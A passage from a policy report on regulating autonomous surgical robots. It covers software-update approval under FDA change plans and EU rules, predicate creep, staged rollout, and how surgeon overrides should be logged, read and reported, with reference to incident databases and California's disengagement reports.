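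Engineers could test the matching algorithm by running both versions on recordings from past operations. Plenty of recordings would be available, but nobody knows exactly where the bone was in each one, so the comparison would show when the versions disagree but not which is right. Tests on plastic bones with built-in markers would show which is right, although these bones are cleaner and more regular than a diseased knee.

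The engineers would also have to choose what to measure. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper for SAGES by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, points out that regulators have no standard metrics for registration. The paper is discussing displays that overlay images on the patient, but the same problem affects a cutting robot. A company should measure the error where the robot will cut, because reporting only the average distance between points and model could miss a model that had turned around the shaft.

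### A plan authorised in advance

A manufacturer can avoid a separate submission for each update by agreeing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress put it into law in 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three parts that the agency described at length in the 2024 version. For the matching algorithm, they might look like this, with invented figures:

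| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer has to set out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes; whether people or software will make them; whether every device gets the same change; how often | One algorithm that uses 40 points, identical on every robot, which hospital staff install |
| Modification protocol | How the company will manage data, retrain any model, test performance against fixed pass marks and carry out the update | On 500 bones that the developers have never used, the error at the cutting surface stays under 1 mm in at least 99% |
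| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests deal with the risks | Shorter surgery against the risk of a rotated model; a separate test for rotation |

If the algorithm passes, the company can release it without going back to the FDA. If only 97% of the bones meet the limit, the company can't do this. It also can't just lower the pass mark, because changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission. If the company released the update anyway, it would be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

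Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. A company could use a plan to add support for another make of CT scanner, or to improve performance in a subgroup of the patients the clearance already covers, but it could not use one to turn a knee robot into a spine robot.

The FDA wrote this guidance for software that uses AI, but a matching algorithm can use ordinary geometry instead. The 2022 law also covers devices without AI. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* reports that the agency issued a broader draft in August 2024, which covers certain software updates as well as changes to things such as packaging and sterilisation. TSolution One could therefore have a change control plan in principle. The 2024 guidance on AI gives six worked examples, including software for ventilator settings and for checking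 feeding tubes on X-rays, but none involves a surgical robot.

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 43 among the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the plans and the test protocol for 83%. For 72%, they covered everything the FDA recommends, including an impact assessment and a way of telling users. A hospital using these documents to check its supplier's planned updates would therefore find gaps for more than a quarter of the plans. Eglovitch does not say whether any of the 43 plans covers a surgical robot.

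A completed update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how the process can work. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its developers had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as for the original version. They kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. This is a sensible template for updates to the matching algorithm, since engineers can run two versions on the same scan. An update to how the robot cuts would need different evidence, because two versions cannot both cut the same patient's knee.

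Surgeons have argued for wider use of the plans. The published version of the SAGES white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, warns that without them, repeated submissions could delay improvements that benefit patients. This argument is convincing for a change with a clear test, such as support for a new scanner. But under a plan, the manufacturer decides whether its own update passes the tests set by the FDA. An independent laboratory should make that decision for changes to where or how a robot cuts, and no plan should let a manufacturer widen the task boundary or remove a check that the surgeon performs.

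### Predicate creep

Without a plan, a 510(k) for the new algorithm would compare the updated robot with an earlier device, usually the company's own previous version. If each version only has to be about as good as the last, small losses can add up. Suppose reviewers accept an average error up to 0.2 mm larger than the previous version's, because a difference that small hardly matters. After five versions, the error could have grown by 1 mm without anyone having approved a loss that large.

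Autonomy can grow in the same way. One version might require the surgeon to touch 70 points on the bone, and the next might require 40. A later version might choose the points for the surgeon to touch, and another might find the bone with a camera and require only a tap on the screen. Each version resembles the one before, but by the last one the surgeon no longer checks the bone by hand.

Lee and colleagues warn that this process, predicate creep, can end with the sudden arrival of a highly complex device. That is a real possibility for TSolution One, which went through four clearances in 18 months, with its knee version relying on the hip version. Those dates alone don't prove that any change was unsafe or that the FDA reviewed one poorly. Finding out would require comparing the latest version with the one surgeons used in the 115-patient trial.

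The law on change plans partly addresses this problem. A company that uses a robot with such a plan as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. But the FDA says that once it clears a later 510(k) that includes those changes, the changed robot can also serve as a predicate. A stronger rule would require manufacturers to compare every new version with both its predecessor and the last version that had clinical evidence, so that reviewers in the example above would see the whole 1 mm.

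### Significant changes and substantial modifications in the EU

In the European Union, a robot's software update may need review by a notified body. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires these bodies to make contracts under which manufacturers submit planned changes to an approved design or intended purpose. The notified body then judges how significant the change is and whether the device still meets the requirements.

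The MDR gives no general definition of a significant change. The best-known guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, and covers devices that still rely on certificates from before the MDR. Under that guidance, a changed algorithm is normally significant, as is software that replaces a required user input with closed-loop control. Bug fixes that pose no safety risk and security updates normally aren't. By analogy, the 40-point algorithm would need the notified body's attention, as would a robot that no longer required the surgeon to touch the bone at all.

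Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles a US change plan, though the Act specifies much less about what the plan must contain. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, use the US system as a comparison and argue for checking compliance throughout a product's life instead of relying mainly on one initial assessment. Their framework combines the overlapping EU laws into a single process, but nobody has tested it on a real device.

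Neither AI test would apply if the new algorithm only fitted a surface to points by a fixed rule. If it used machine learning, the manufacturer might still argue that it was not a "safety component" and so not high-risk. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes components that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, and a company could describe faster matching in those terms. But a component that determines where a cutter goes is better regarded as affecting safety, however the manufacturer describes it.

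The same regulation also lets notified bodies that already work under the MDR assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the new duties begin, so these bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act to keep assessing high-risk AI.

Under the Commission's proposed revision of the MDR, the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications would no longer apply directly to medical robots, and a notified body would judge each update under the MDR alone. The revision's final wording would determine whether manufacturers could still get planned changes approved in advance.

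### The reward for leaving a design unchanged

The grace period in the 2026 amendment gives manufacturers a reason to avoid some updates. As Cuatrecasas explains, a model on sale before August 2028 loses its exemption from the new duties if its design changes significantly.

Suppose a company sells its first AI-guided bone robot in July 2028 and its engineers find a better matching algorithm in 2030. The company can release it and go through the full assessment, or hold it back. It can also split it into several small updates and argue that none is significant, which would be a European form of predicate creep.

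This incentive has arisen in Europe before. Amendments in 2023 let many devices with pre-MDR certificates stay on sale until the end of 2028, provided that their design and intended purpose did not change significantly. There is good reason for such rules, since a hospital may use a robot for ten years and a new law should not suddenly make a working model unsaleable. Manufacturers of exempt robots must still comply with the MDR, and can be liable if they fail to supply an update needed for safety.

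The exemption may be shorter for robots meant for public hospitals. *Article 111, EU AI Act*, as worded before the 2026 amendment, required systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority for this purpose.

The Commission could remove much of the bad incentive through guidance. A correction that only makes a robot safer should not end the exemption, and regulators should judge a series of small changes by their combined effect.

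### Recalls after software changes

Recall data give some support to the concern that updates introduce faults. The FDA examined 3,140 US medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the fault came from a change the manufacturer made after the product first went on sale.

These figures show that a company can introduce a dangerous fault into a product it already knows well. They are old and cover all medical devices, so they do not give a rate for surgical robots. They also leave out the thousands of changes that worked, so they don't show that 79% of updates were faulty or that updating was riskier than leaving the software alone. Computers have since become a larger source of trouble. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues attributed almost 23% of US device recalls from 2006 to 2011 to computer failures, including hardware as well as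 software failures.

A count of surgical robot recalls caused by software changes would be more useful. The FDA's public recall database gives a cause for each recall and has separate categories for original software design and later software changes. Researchers would still have to read the notices closely to tell whether an update caused the recall or fixed the fault, because companies often correct faults by issuing updates.

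### Whether a hospital may refuse

Given this record, a hospital has good reason to want a say in approving updates. It could repeat its acceptance test after the update, much as physicists do with a CyberKnife, and find out before operating on a patient whether the new algorithm suits its CT scanner and the order in which its surgeons touch the bone. The hospital also knows when it has enough trained staff to introduce a change safely.

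A manufacturer can answer that the old version has faults too, and that each week of delay exposes patients to a problem the company has already fixed. The manufacturer also has to support every version still in use. If hospitals could accept or reject each of five updates separately, there could be 2⁵ = 32 combinations of software, and the company would struggle to test them all. If hospitals could only delay updates and had to install them in order, there would be at most six versions, counting the original.

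Once a security patch is released, robots that have not yet received it may be at greater risk than before, because an attacker who studies the patch can often work out which weakness it closes. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of connected devices to fix known, unacceptable weaknesses on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible. The FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance covers the documents they should submit under this law. But the law only requires manufacturers to supply patches, and hospitals still have to install them.

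The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of update, and manufacturers should release these separately wherever possible. A patch for the network software should not also contain a new matching algorithm. The hospital could then install the patch within days and take longer over the algorithm. If a patch has to change the software that moves the arm, the hospital can disconnect the robot from the network while it runs a short test, provided the robot works offline.

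A hospital should have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to test any update that changes how the robot operates and to train its staff. It should be able to extend that period if it finds a specific fault and reports it to the manufacturer, but not to keep running the old version indefinitely. A hospital that still distrusts the new version can refuse it by taking the robot out of use, which protects patients without requiring the manufacturer to support software it has replaced.

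A manufacturer that can install updates remotely could bypass the hospital's right to hold them back. Under the FDA's guidance, companies with a change plan should tell users that the device may need updates and that these may alter its performance. This doesn't give the hospital the power to refuse an update, so it should write a waiting period into the purchase contract.

A hospital should not modify the algorithm on its own to solve a local problem. Khan and Saeed note that an organisation that substantially modifies a system can take on the provider's duties under the AI Act. Few hospitals have the staff to meet those duties, and the manufacturer's later tests would not cover the hospital's modified version.

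### Notice, gradual release and rollback

The surgeon has to know about a change even if the hospital has approved it. If the new algorithm needs 40 points, most of them close to the joint, a surgeon who follows the old routine could produce the rotated match that the engineers feared.

Manufacturers do not always tell users about updates directly. Eglovitch reports that among devices whose change plans described how to notify users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the device's interface and 30% used direct correspondence. Many used more than one method. A surgeon who has done 200 operations with a robot is unlikely to reread the manual, so a revised manual alone is poor notice. The robot should display a short message before the first operation with the new version, and the surgeon should confirm having read it.

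The article *Predetermined Change Control Plans* also stresses version control and a record of each change. If knee replacements start coming out badly aligned in March, investigators need to know which software version the robot used in each operation.

Even good tests before release can miss a problem, so the manufacturer should send the update to a few hospitals first. Suppose registration normally fails in 3% of operations and the new algorithm raises this to 15%. A hospital plans to stop using the update after three failures in its first 20 operations. This rule would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time if the failure rate were still 3%, but it would catch the worse algorithm only about 60% of the time.

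If five hospitals pooled their first 100 operations and stopped after eight failures, they would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 99% chance of catching the problem. This is a strong argument for having the manufacturer coordinate the release, with a stopping rule fixed in advance, rather than leaving each hospital to watch its own results.

The manufacturer should be able to restore the old version of the software after an update, and it should test this before releasing the update. Surgical plans made with the new version may not open in the old one, and going back could reopen a security hole. In the United States, a company that withdraws an update to reduce a risk to health generally has to report this to the FDA within ten working days. The hospital can stop using the robot the day a problem appears and do the next day's knee operations by hand. It should not wait for the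 manufacturer to finish investigating.

### Robots that go on learning

All these steps require a finished version that people can test. A robot that keeps learning in the operating room may change a little after every patient, with no obvious point at which to approve the new version.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic software changes and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on these changes. It distinguishes changes made to every device from those that adapt one device to a clinic or patient. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that even an authorised plan does not give a manufacturer general permission for autonomous learning.

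Local learning is a particular problem for surgical robots. After six months, two robots of the same model could behave differently, so tests on one would be less useful for predicting the other's behavior. If surgeons correct a robot's large errors but tolerate small ones, it may also treat the small ones as correct and repeat them.

Hospitals may not know whether a robot learns in this way. Lee and colleagues quote the marketing claim that the machine learning in ARTAS iX, a hair-transplant robot, "learns new patterns to deliver continuous improvement". This could mean that each robot changes in the clinic, in which case the clinic's acceptance test would soon go out of date. It could also mean that the company trains better versions and releases them later, so the test would last until the next release.

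If a robot relies on another company's general-purpose AI model, that company may retrain the model and change the robot's behaviour without any action by the hospital. Khan and Saeed raise this danger for medical AI generally. The robot's manufacturer should keep a fixed copy of the model and replace it only through its own update process.

*AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, a paper by a King's College London team, calls for broader changes to licensing routes, device classes, compliance standards and monitoring after sale. It argues that these are needed because regulators authorise a device in the form the company submits, while an adaptive robot may change afterwards. Its more specific proposals include standard protocols for updates, spot checks by regulators, records that auditors can follow and automatic checks for declining performance.

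Spot checks would be especially useful because they would let a regulator repeat some of the tests whose results the manufacturer judges itself under a change plan. Automatic checks are more limited. A bone-milling robot could compare each finished cut with the surgical plan and warn staff if the average error was growing, but this check would not detect an increase in ligament injuries.

The team also expects future robots to keep refining their movements during use, which would make any spot check hard to interpret. For now, it would be safer for manufacturers to collect data from operations, train the software away from patients, and release the result as an ordinary update. Robots would improve more slowly, and perhaps fit each surgeon less well, but reviewers would know what software they were approving.

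## Who should record overrides and read the records

A rule to withdraw an update after eight failures works only if every hospital counts failures the same way and knows which software version its robot was running. Overrides are harder to count than failed registrations because an override depends on a person's judgment as well as the robot.

### What counts as an override

A surgeon can override a bone-milling robot by pressing the emergency stop, taking over and finishing the cut by hand, rejecting the plan before cutting starts, or adjusting a parameter such as the depth of a cut. A log of only emergency stops would not show that a surgeon moves the planned shin-bone cut by 1 mm in almost every operation, a habit that may be good evidence of a bias in the planning software.

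When TSolution One halts itself because its probes detect that a bone has moved, the log should record the halt separately from human overrides. Combining the two would make it unclear whether people or sensors were catching the errors. The accidental shut-off in the American trial is a borderline case, because somebody may have stopped the robot without meaning to. Engineers would want to know about it, since the cause could be a badly placed control.

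A complete entry might look like this for an invented operation in which a tendon slips towards the cutter:

| Field | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Stop pressed at 10:42:07.3; cutter at rest at 10:42:07.4 | Robot |
| Software | Control software 4.2.1, planning software 3.0 | Robot |
| Robot state | Milling the thigh bone, 61% complete, cutter moving at 4 mm per second | Robot |
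| Sensor data | Cutter position and force for ten seconds either side of the stop; bone movement 0.2 mm; registration fit 0.7 mm | Robot |
| Who acted | Supervising surgeon, with the stop button at the table | Robot for the button, hospital for the name |
| Stated reason | Tendon moving towards the cutter | Surgeon, before leaving the operating room |
| Immediate outcome | Assistant moved the tendon; milling resumed after 94 seconds; no visible injury | Surgeon |
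| Later outcome | No tendon injury at the six-week check | Hospital |

The robot can fill in the upper half of the override record by itself. The surgeon has to supply the reason for the override, because a robot that cannot distinguish tendon from bone would record only that someone stopped it. The patient's later outcome is the easiest part to miss, because by then the patient has gone home and the surgeon has moved on to other cases.

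In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for software that coordinates care, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. Before it acts, their system saves a copy of the available information, so that reviewers can judge a decision by the information it had then. It also records the alternatives it considered and who confirmed the action. They have demonstrated it on past patient records, not in live care. A surgical robot should save the plan and the registration in the same way, because a surgeon may change both after an override.

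### Why override rates mislead

Suppose two robots each perform 10,000 steps. Robot A makes an error in 2% of them, and its surgeon catches half of the errors. Robot B makes an error in 1%, and its surgeon catches them all. Both logs show 100 overrides, a rate of 1%, but Robot A also makes 100 errors that its surgeon misses.

Needless stops complicate the figure further. If *e* is the share of steps the robot gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the surgeon catches, and *f* the share of correct steps the surgeon stops anyway, then

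override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If the override rate falls after an update, the robot may have improved, the surgeons may have learned not to intervene when it hesitates harmlessly, or they may have stopped watching closely. The rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

To tell these explanations apart, somebody has to examine the steps that nobody stopped. For bone milling, staff can compare the finished cuts with the plan and monitor patients for tendon and nerve injuries. The proposed test with planted faults on plastic knees would estimate *c* directly.

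Another method borrows from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. A second reviewer watches video of the operations and marks errors independently. Suppose this reviewer notices 80% of them. For Robot A, the reviewer finds 160 errors, 80 of which the surgeon had stopped. The surgeon therefore seems to catch about half, so the 100 overrides imply about 200 errors in all. For Robot B, the reviewer finds 80 errors, all of which the surgeon had stopped, which implies a total of 100.

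The estimate assumes that the surgeon and the reviewer miss errors independently. If blood hides the same errors from both, the true total will be higher than the estimate. Somebody has to remove needless stops from the count before making the estimate. The reviewer's clips also have to end before the robot halts, so that the reviewer can't see that the surgeon stopped it.

Wu and colleagues likewise advise reading override rates together with near misses. In their scheme, if clinicians override a check more often than a set limit, the hospital tests a new threshold in the background and adopts it only after clinicians review the results. This is sensible because a high override rate can result from errors by either the software or the clinicians.

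### Capturing and storing the log

Capturing, storing, reading and reporting overrides are separate jobs, and the law is much more specific about some than others. Only the manufacturer can build the robot to capture them. The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the AI Act's rule on record-keeping, which requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor both the product after sale and its operation in the hospital.

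The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record details such as when each use began and ended and who verified the results. Article 12 does not mention overrides, so a manufacturer of surgical robots could argue that a log of error codes was enough, even if it never recorded why a surgeon pressed the stop button. The recording duty also starts only in August 2028 and may not cover a robot that follows a fixed cutting file.

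Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, may add some detail. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, gives the standard a 2026 date on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still labels the European version a final draft. There is no sign that ISO had published the international standard by early December.

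A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as a new user. It also covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what the instructions for use must explain. But it is not specific to any sector, so it will not define whether a 1 mm change to a plan is an override. The IEC's standard for surgical robots would be a better place for that definition.

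The manufacturer must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The European Commission's text of Article 26 gives the hospital the same duty for logs under its own control. If a robot sends all its logs to the manufacturer and keeps no local copy, the hospital may have nothing to store.

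The log should last at least as long as a patient can bring a claim. Six months is far too short for a joint implant, since the EU's time limit for latent injuries is 25 years. The cost of storage doesn't justify deleting the log sooner. Ten sensors, each taking 1,000 four-byte readings a second, produce about 0.8 megabytes in 20 seconds, so 20 seconds of sensor data for each of 10,000 overrides would fit on a cheap memory stick.

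The record also has to survive the event it describes, so an autonomous robot's recorder should have its own battery and memory. The *Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5 over power failures, and quotes a report in which a hospital lost power and the robot would not restart properly. Staff could not access the system's logs, so they released the robot manually and finished the operation by keyhole surgery without it.

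Wu and colleagues also deal with tampering. Each entry in their log contains a code computed from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. They concede that this reveals edits but does not prevent them, and that someone with enough access could still delete the end of the log. Sending copies to both the hospital and the manufacturer straight after the operation would help, because neither could then change the record without creating a mismatch between the copies.

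### Reading and reporting

A log that meets every storage rule is still useless if nobody reads it. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system, and manufacturers must monitor their products after sale, but neither rule sets a deadline for reading override records.

The hospital should name someone to read every override and a random sample of uneventful steps within a week, while the people involved still remember the operation. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 steps is large enough to give a reviewer who can recognise missed errors a 95% chance of finding at least one if they occur in 1% of steps. The manufacturer should then pool the results by software version.

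Harm is the main trigger for reporting to a regulator. In the United States, under 21 CFR Part 803, hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have contributed to, and must tell the manufacturer about any serious injury, within ten working days. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report to the FDA any such death or injury, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

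In the EU, the MDR requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, including those that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. But the event must first meet the MDR's definition of an "incident". The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on reporting under the AI Act, cites this definition, which includes malfunctions, deterioration in the device's performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and use errors caused by ergonomics.

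The AI Act adds little to incident reporting. It doesn't require reports of ordinary incidents, and for medical devices the European Commission's *Article 73* limits reports of serious incidents to breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. An incident such as a cut tendon is therefore reported under the MDR.

These rules leave a gap when the surgeon succeeds. In each of the cases below, an override prevents any injury.

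| What happened | Hospital in the US | Manufacturer in the US | Manufacturer in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendon slips towards the cutter and the surgeon stops the robot | No duty to report | Probably no duty, because the robot worked as designed | Probably no duty, unless the design or instructions contributed |
| A software fault sends the cutter off its path and the surgeon stops it | No duty to report | Must report if it learns of the fault and a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury | Must report if it learns of the fault and serious injury might have followed |
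| The surgeon rejects a plan with an unsuitable implant size | No duty to report | Depends on whether the software malfunctioned | Depends on whether the software malfunctioned |

The software fault is the most worrying of these. The manufacturer has to report it, but the American hospital does not have to tell the manufacturer about it. If the surgeon had been half a second slower and the cutter had severed a nerve, the hospital would have had ten days to report it. A robot that transmits its logs would partly solve this problem, though an engineer who sees only a stop and a normal force reading may think the stop was unnecessary.

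US law should require hospitals to tell the manufacturer about any override that stopped a movement likely to cause serious injury. A monthly total would be enough for the slipping tendon, because what matters is how often it slips.

### What the FDA's incident database contains

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. The FDA's *TPLC*, a page that brings together clearances, reports and recalls for a type of device, gives these totals for the category that includes da Vinci:

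| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,997 |
| 2022 | 5,727 |
| 2023 | 10,898 |
| 2024 | 12,872 |
| 2025 | 49,305 |
| 2026, part of the year | 33,444 |

Surgeons control these robots throughout each operation, so the figures provide little evidence about autonomy, but they do show what people can and cannot learn from an incident database. Reports nearly quadrupled in 2025, growing far faster than the number of operations, and nobody seems to have established why. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations that year, so there were about 16 reports per 1,000 operations.

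Most of the reports concern equipment, not injuries. Of about 114,000 reports since 2021, some 43,000 mention material that split, cut or tore, and 88,000 list no clinical signs or symptoms in the patient. About 2,700 mention unintended system motion and 2,600 unintended movement, which would both matter a great deal for an autonomous robot. The device problems listed on the page don't include a clinician's decision to stop or take over, so a researcher who wanted to count overrides would have to read the free text.

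There are almost no records to read for robots that cut by themselves. The FDA's clearance letter *TSolution One w/ACG surgical System* (2015) places the robot under two product codes. One is for systems that prepare the thigh bone for a hip implant, and the FDA's *TPLC* page for that code lists two reports in 2021 and one in 2022. None of the three records an injury, though one lacks information about the patient. There could be so few reports because the robot was very safe, because few surgeons used it, or because few people reported problems.

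The other code covers the knee version along with many surgeon-guided robots and navigation systems. DeviceClearance's *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, an unofficial page that draws on FDA data, lists 13,916 reports under that code, including 11 deaths and 2,799 injuries, but does not separate them by device. Nobody can calculate a complication rate for TSolution One from that total, and no official count seems to exist for autonomous robots as a group.

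Searching the text is laborious too. For the *Citizen Petition*, researchers began with 2,435 reports that matched their search terms for da Vinci robots and power problems. Of these, 928 had been received since the start of 2025, and 50 of those listed the da Vinci 5's clearance number. The researchers read all 50 and concluded that at least 17, and perhaps as many as 35, described the fault. They also found that some reports have no clearance number or the wrong one, so filtering by that number probably removed relevant cases. The petitioners want a recall, so they have an interest in finding more cases, but the wide range suggests they were candid about the doubtful ones.

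Inspections provide more direct evidence of under-reporting by the manufacturer. According to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a summary of an inspection of Intuitive that ended on 5 November 2025, the company had failed to submit incident reports within 30 days. An August 2021 inspection, also summarised by Global Key Solutions, found that the company had failed to identify reportable events and had incomplete complaint files. These are inspectors' observations, not final rulings. If Intuitive was clearing a backlog, that might explain some of the 2025 increase.

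AI-enabled devices raise the same difficulties. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, in an investigation published in February 2026 and carried in full in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least 115 of the reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

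The most striking case was TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its makers added machine learning, and at least 100 in about four years afterwards. At least 10 people were injured, according to the later reports. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the AI without knowing how many operations surgeons performed in each period, or whether publicity prompted more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, denies there is credible evidence of any causal connection. TruDi does not move anything itself, so a surgeon could ignore its guidance.

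Reuters found that FDA staffing is another obstacle to reading such reports and assessing devices. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled. The government says it applies the same standards as before and is still recruiting. Requiring manufacturers to submit thousands of override records would achieve little if the FDA lacked the staff to analyse them.

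### Recorders in the operating room

A robot's log and a surgeon's written report each give one side of an operation. In *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) call the written report "a sanitized summary of events" because the surgeon dictates it afterwards. They describe several findings that researchers could hardly have obtained from written reports alone.

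The OR Black Box, a system from Surgical Safety Technologies in Toronto, records video, sound, physiological data and room conditions on a common timeline. Analysts who reviewed its recordings by hand found a median of 20 errors per operation. Autonomous robots did not perform these operations, and an error in such an analysis need not harm anyone. The figure is still a useful baseline, because a robot's log listing five errors in an operation might otherwise alarm people. It also means that a log needs a scale of severity, or readers will miss the serious overrides among the trivial ones.

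Video is especially valuable when surgeons do not realise they have made a mistake. One analysis used written records and 22 videotapes to study 252 bile duct injuries during gallbladder removal, and found that the main cause in 97% of cases was that the surgeon had mistaken one duct for another. A surgeon who misreads the anatomy and wrongly stops a robot could sincerely enter "robot cutting the wrong duct" as the reason, and somebody could correct that entry only by checking a recording.

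Recordings can also show where surgeons depart from the rules. Surgeons removing a gallbladder are supposed to expose the ducts in a standard way before cutting, but video audits found that they did this correctly in only 9% to 16% of operations. Similar audits could check whether surgeons supervising a bone-milling robot keep the tendons out of its path.

Reviewing video of every operation takes a lot of time. A hospital that performed 200 robotic knee replacements a year, at 90 minutes each, would accumulate 300 hours of video. Mascagni and colleagues think manual expert review is unsustainable at that scale and hope that AI can do much of it. Until such software has proved reliable for a given operation, it would be better for people to watch the minutes around each override and a random sample of the rest.

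### Who controls the data

The manufacturer usually holds the machine's log and the hospital holds the video. Investigating an override properly requires both, with synchronized timestamps. The profession has not agreed on how to arrange this, and the Society of Robotic Surgery listed "Governance around Black Box to use as a learning system" as a topic for its July 2026 session on regulation.

Manufacturers should not be the only ones holding the raw logs, because they could then decide which parts to show. As Chan warned, a manufacturer may also have designed the record with its own liability in mind. Manufacturers do have a fair argument for controlling access, since the logs can reveal how their software works and outsiders may misread them. That argument justifies keeping the logs confidential and putting them in a readable format.

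Hospitals have to protect the privacy of patients and staff, whose bodies, faces and conversations may be on the video. They could reduce the intrusion by deleting everything after a fixed period except the clips around overrides and the sampled steps. They should not be allowed to delete a clip once somebody has reported an injury.

Surgeons fear that a hospital will use the recordings to discipline them, or that a patient's lawyer will play them in court. This affects safety as well as fairness, because a surgeon who expects every stop to count against them may hesitate before stopping the robot, or record the most harmless reason on the list. Many US states keep hospitals' internal peer reviews out of lawsuits, and federal law protects some analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. Neither protection generally covers the original medical record.

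The log may also help surgeons more than they expect, because it can show that no one had time to stop a cutter that veered off its path.

Patients need access to the records to find out whether somebody could have prevented their injury. Even a court case may not make the answer public. Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued over TruDi. In one case, the patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not examine those records because they were under a protective order. Court-ordered disclosure may therefore help the patient who sues without warning other hospitals.

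A reasonable compromise would put the time, the robot's movements, the software version and the surgeon's brief reason for the override in the patient's record, where the patient could see them. The team's later discussion of what it could have done better would stay confidential, except in cases of recklessness or deliberate harm. The surgeon's reason is the only field that explains why the override happened, and leaving it out would make the rest much less useful to everyone else, though surgeons might object that even a brief reason can look bad in court. An independent investigator should be able to see the whole record, including the video, even if no patient has sued.

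### California's disengagement reports

California's rules for self-driving cars provide a precedent for publishing overrides, but surgical robots have no equivalent. In 2014, the state began to require companies testing these cars on public roads to report *disengagements* every year, meaning occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Companies also reported how far they had driven, so anyone could calculate the rate of disengagements.

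The disengagement rates depended heavily on what a company counted. Apple reported nearly 70,000 disengagements in about 80,000 miles for 2018, or roughly one every 1.1 miles. Partway through the year it began counting "important" disengagements separately, and by that measure it had 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Its cars may have improved over the year, but not enough to explain a difference of well over a thousandfold.

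Companies also chose where to drive. A car on quiet suburban streets needs less help than one in central San Francisco, just as a robot needs less help with a straightforward knee than with a badly deformed one. The reports covered only testing and excluded commercial service, when many more people would be exposed to any remaining faults.

The worst flaw for surgery would be the pressure on the supervisor not to take over. News reports ranked companies by miles per disengagement, which gave each company a reason to want fewer takeovers. A test driver may cause no harm by waiting a moment longer to see whether the car will correct itself, but a surgeon who waits near a nerve could injure the patient.

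The regulator should define "override" for the public record on surgical robots, and the record should continue for as long as the robot is on the market. It should give the number of operations and break down the results by procedure, case difficulty and software version. Each override rate should appear beside the rate of errors that reviewers found in the steps nobody stopped. Otherwise, a company could improve its published record simply by having surgeons intervene less.

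## Who should tell the patient about the remaining risk

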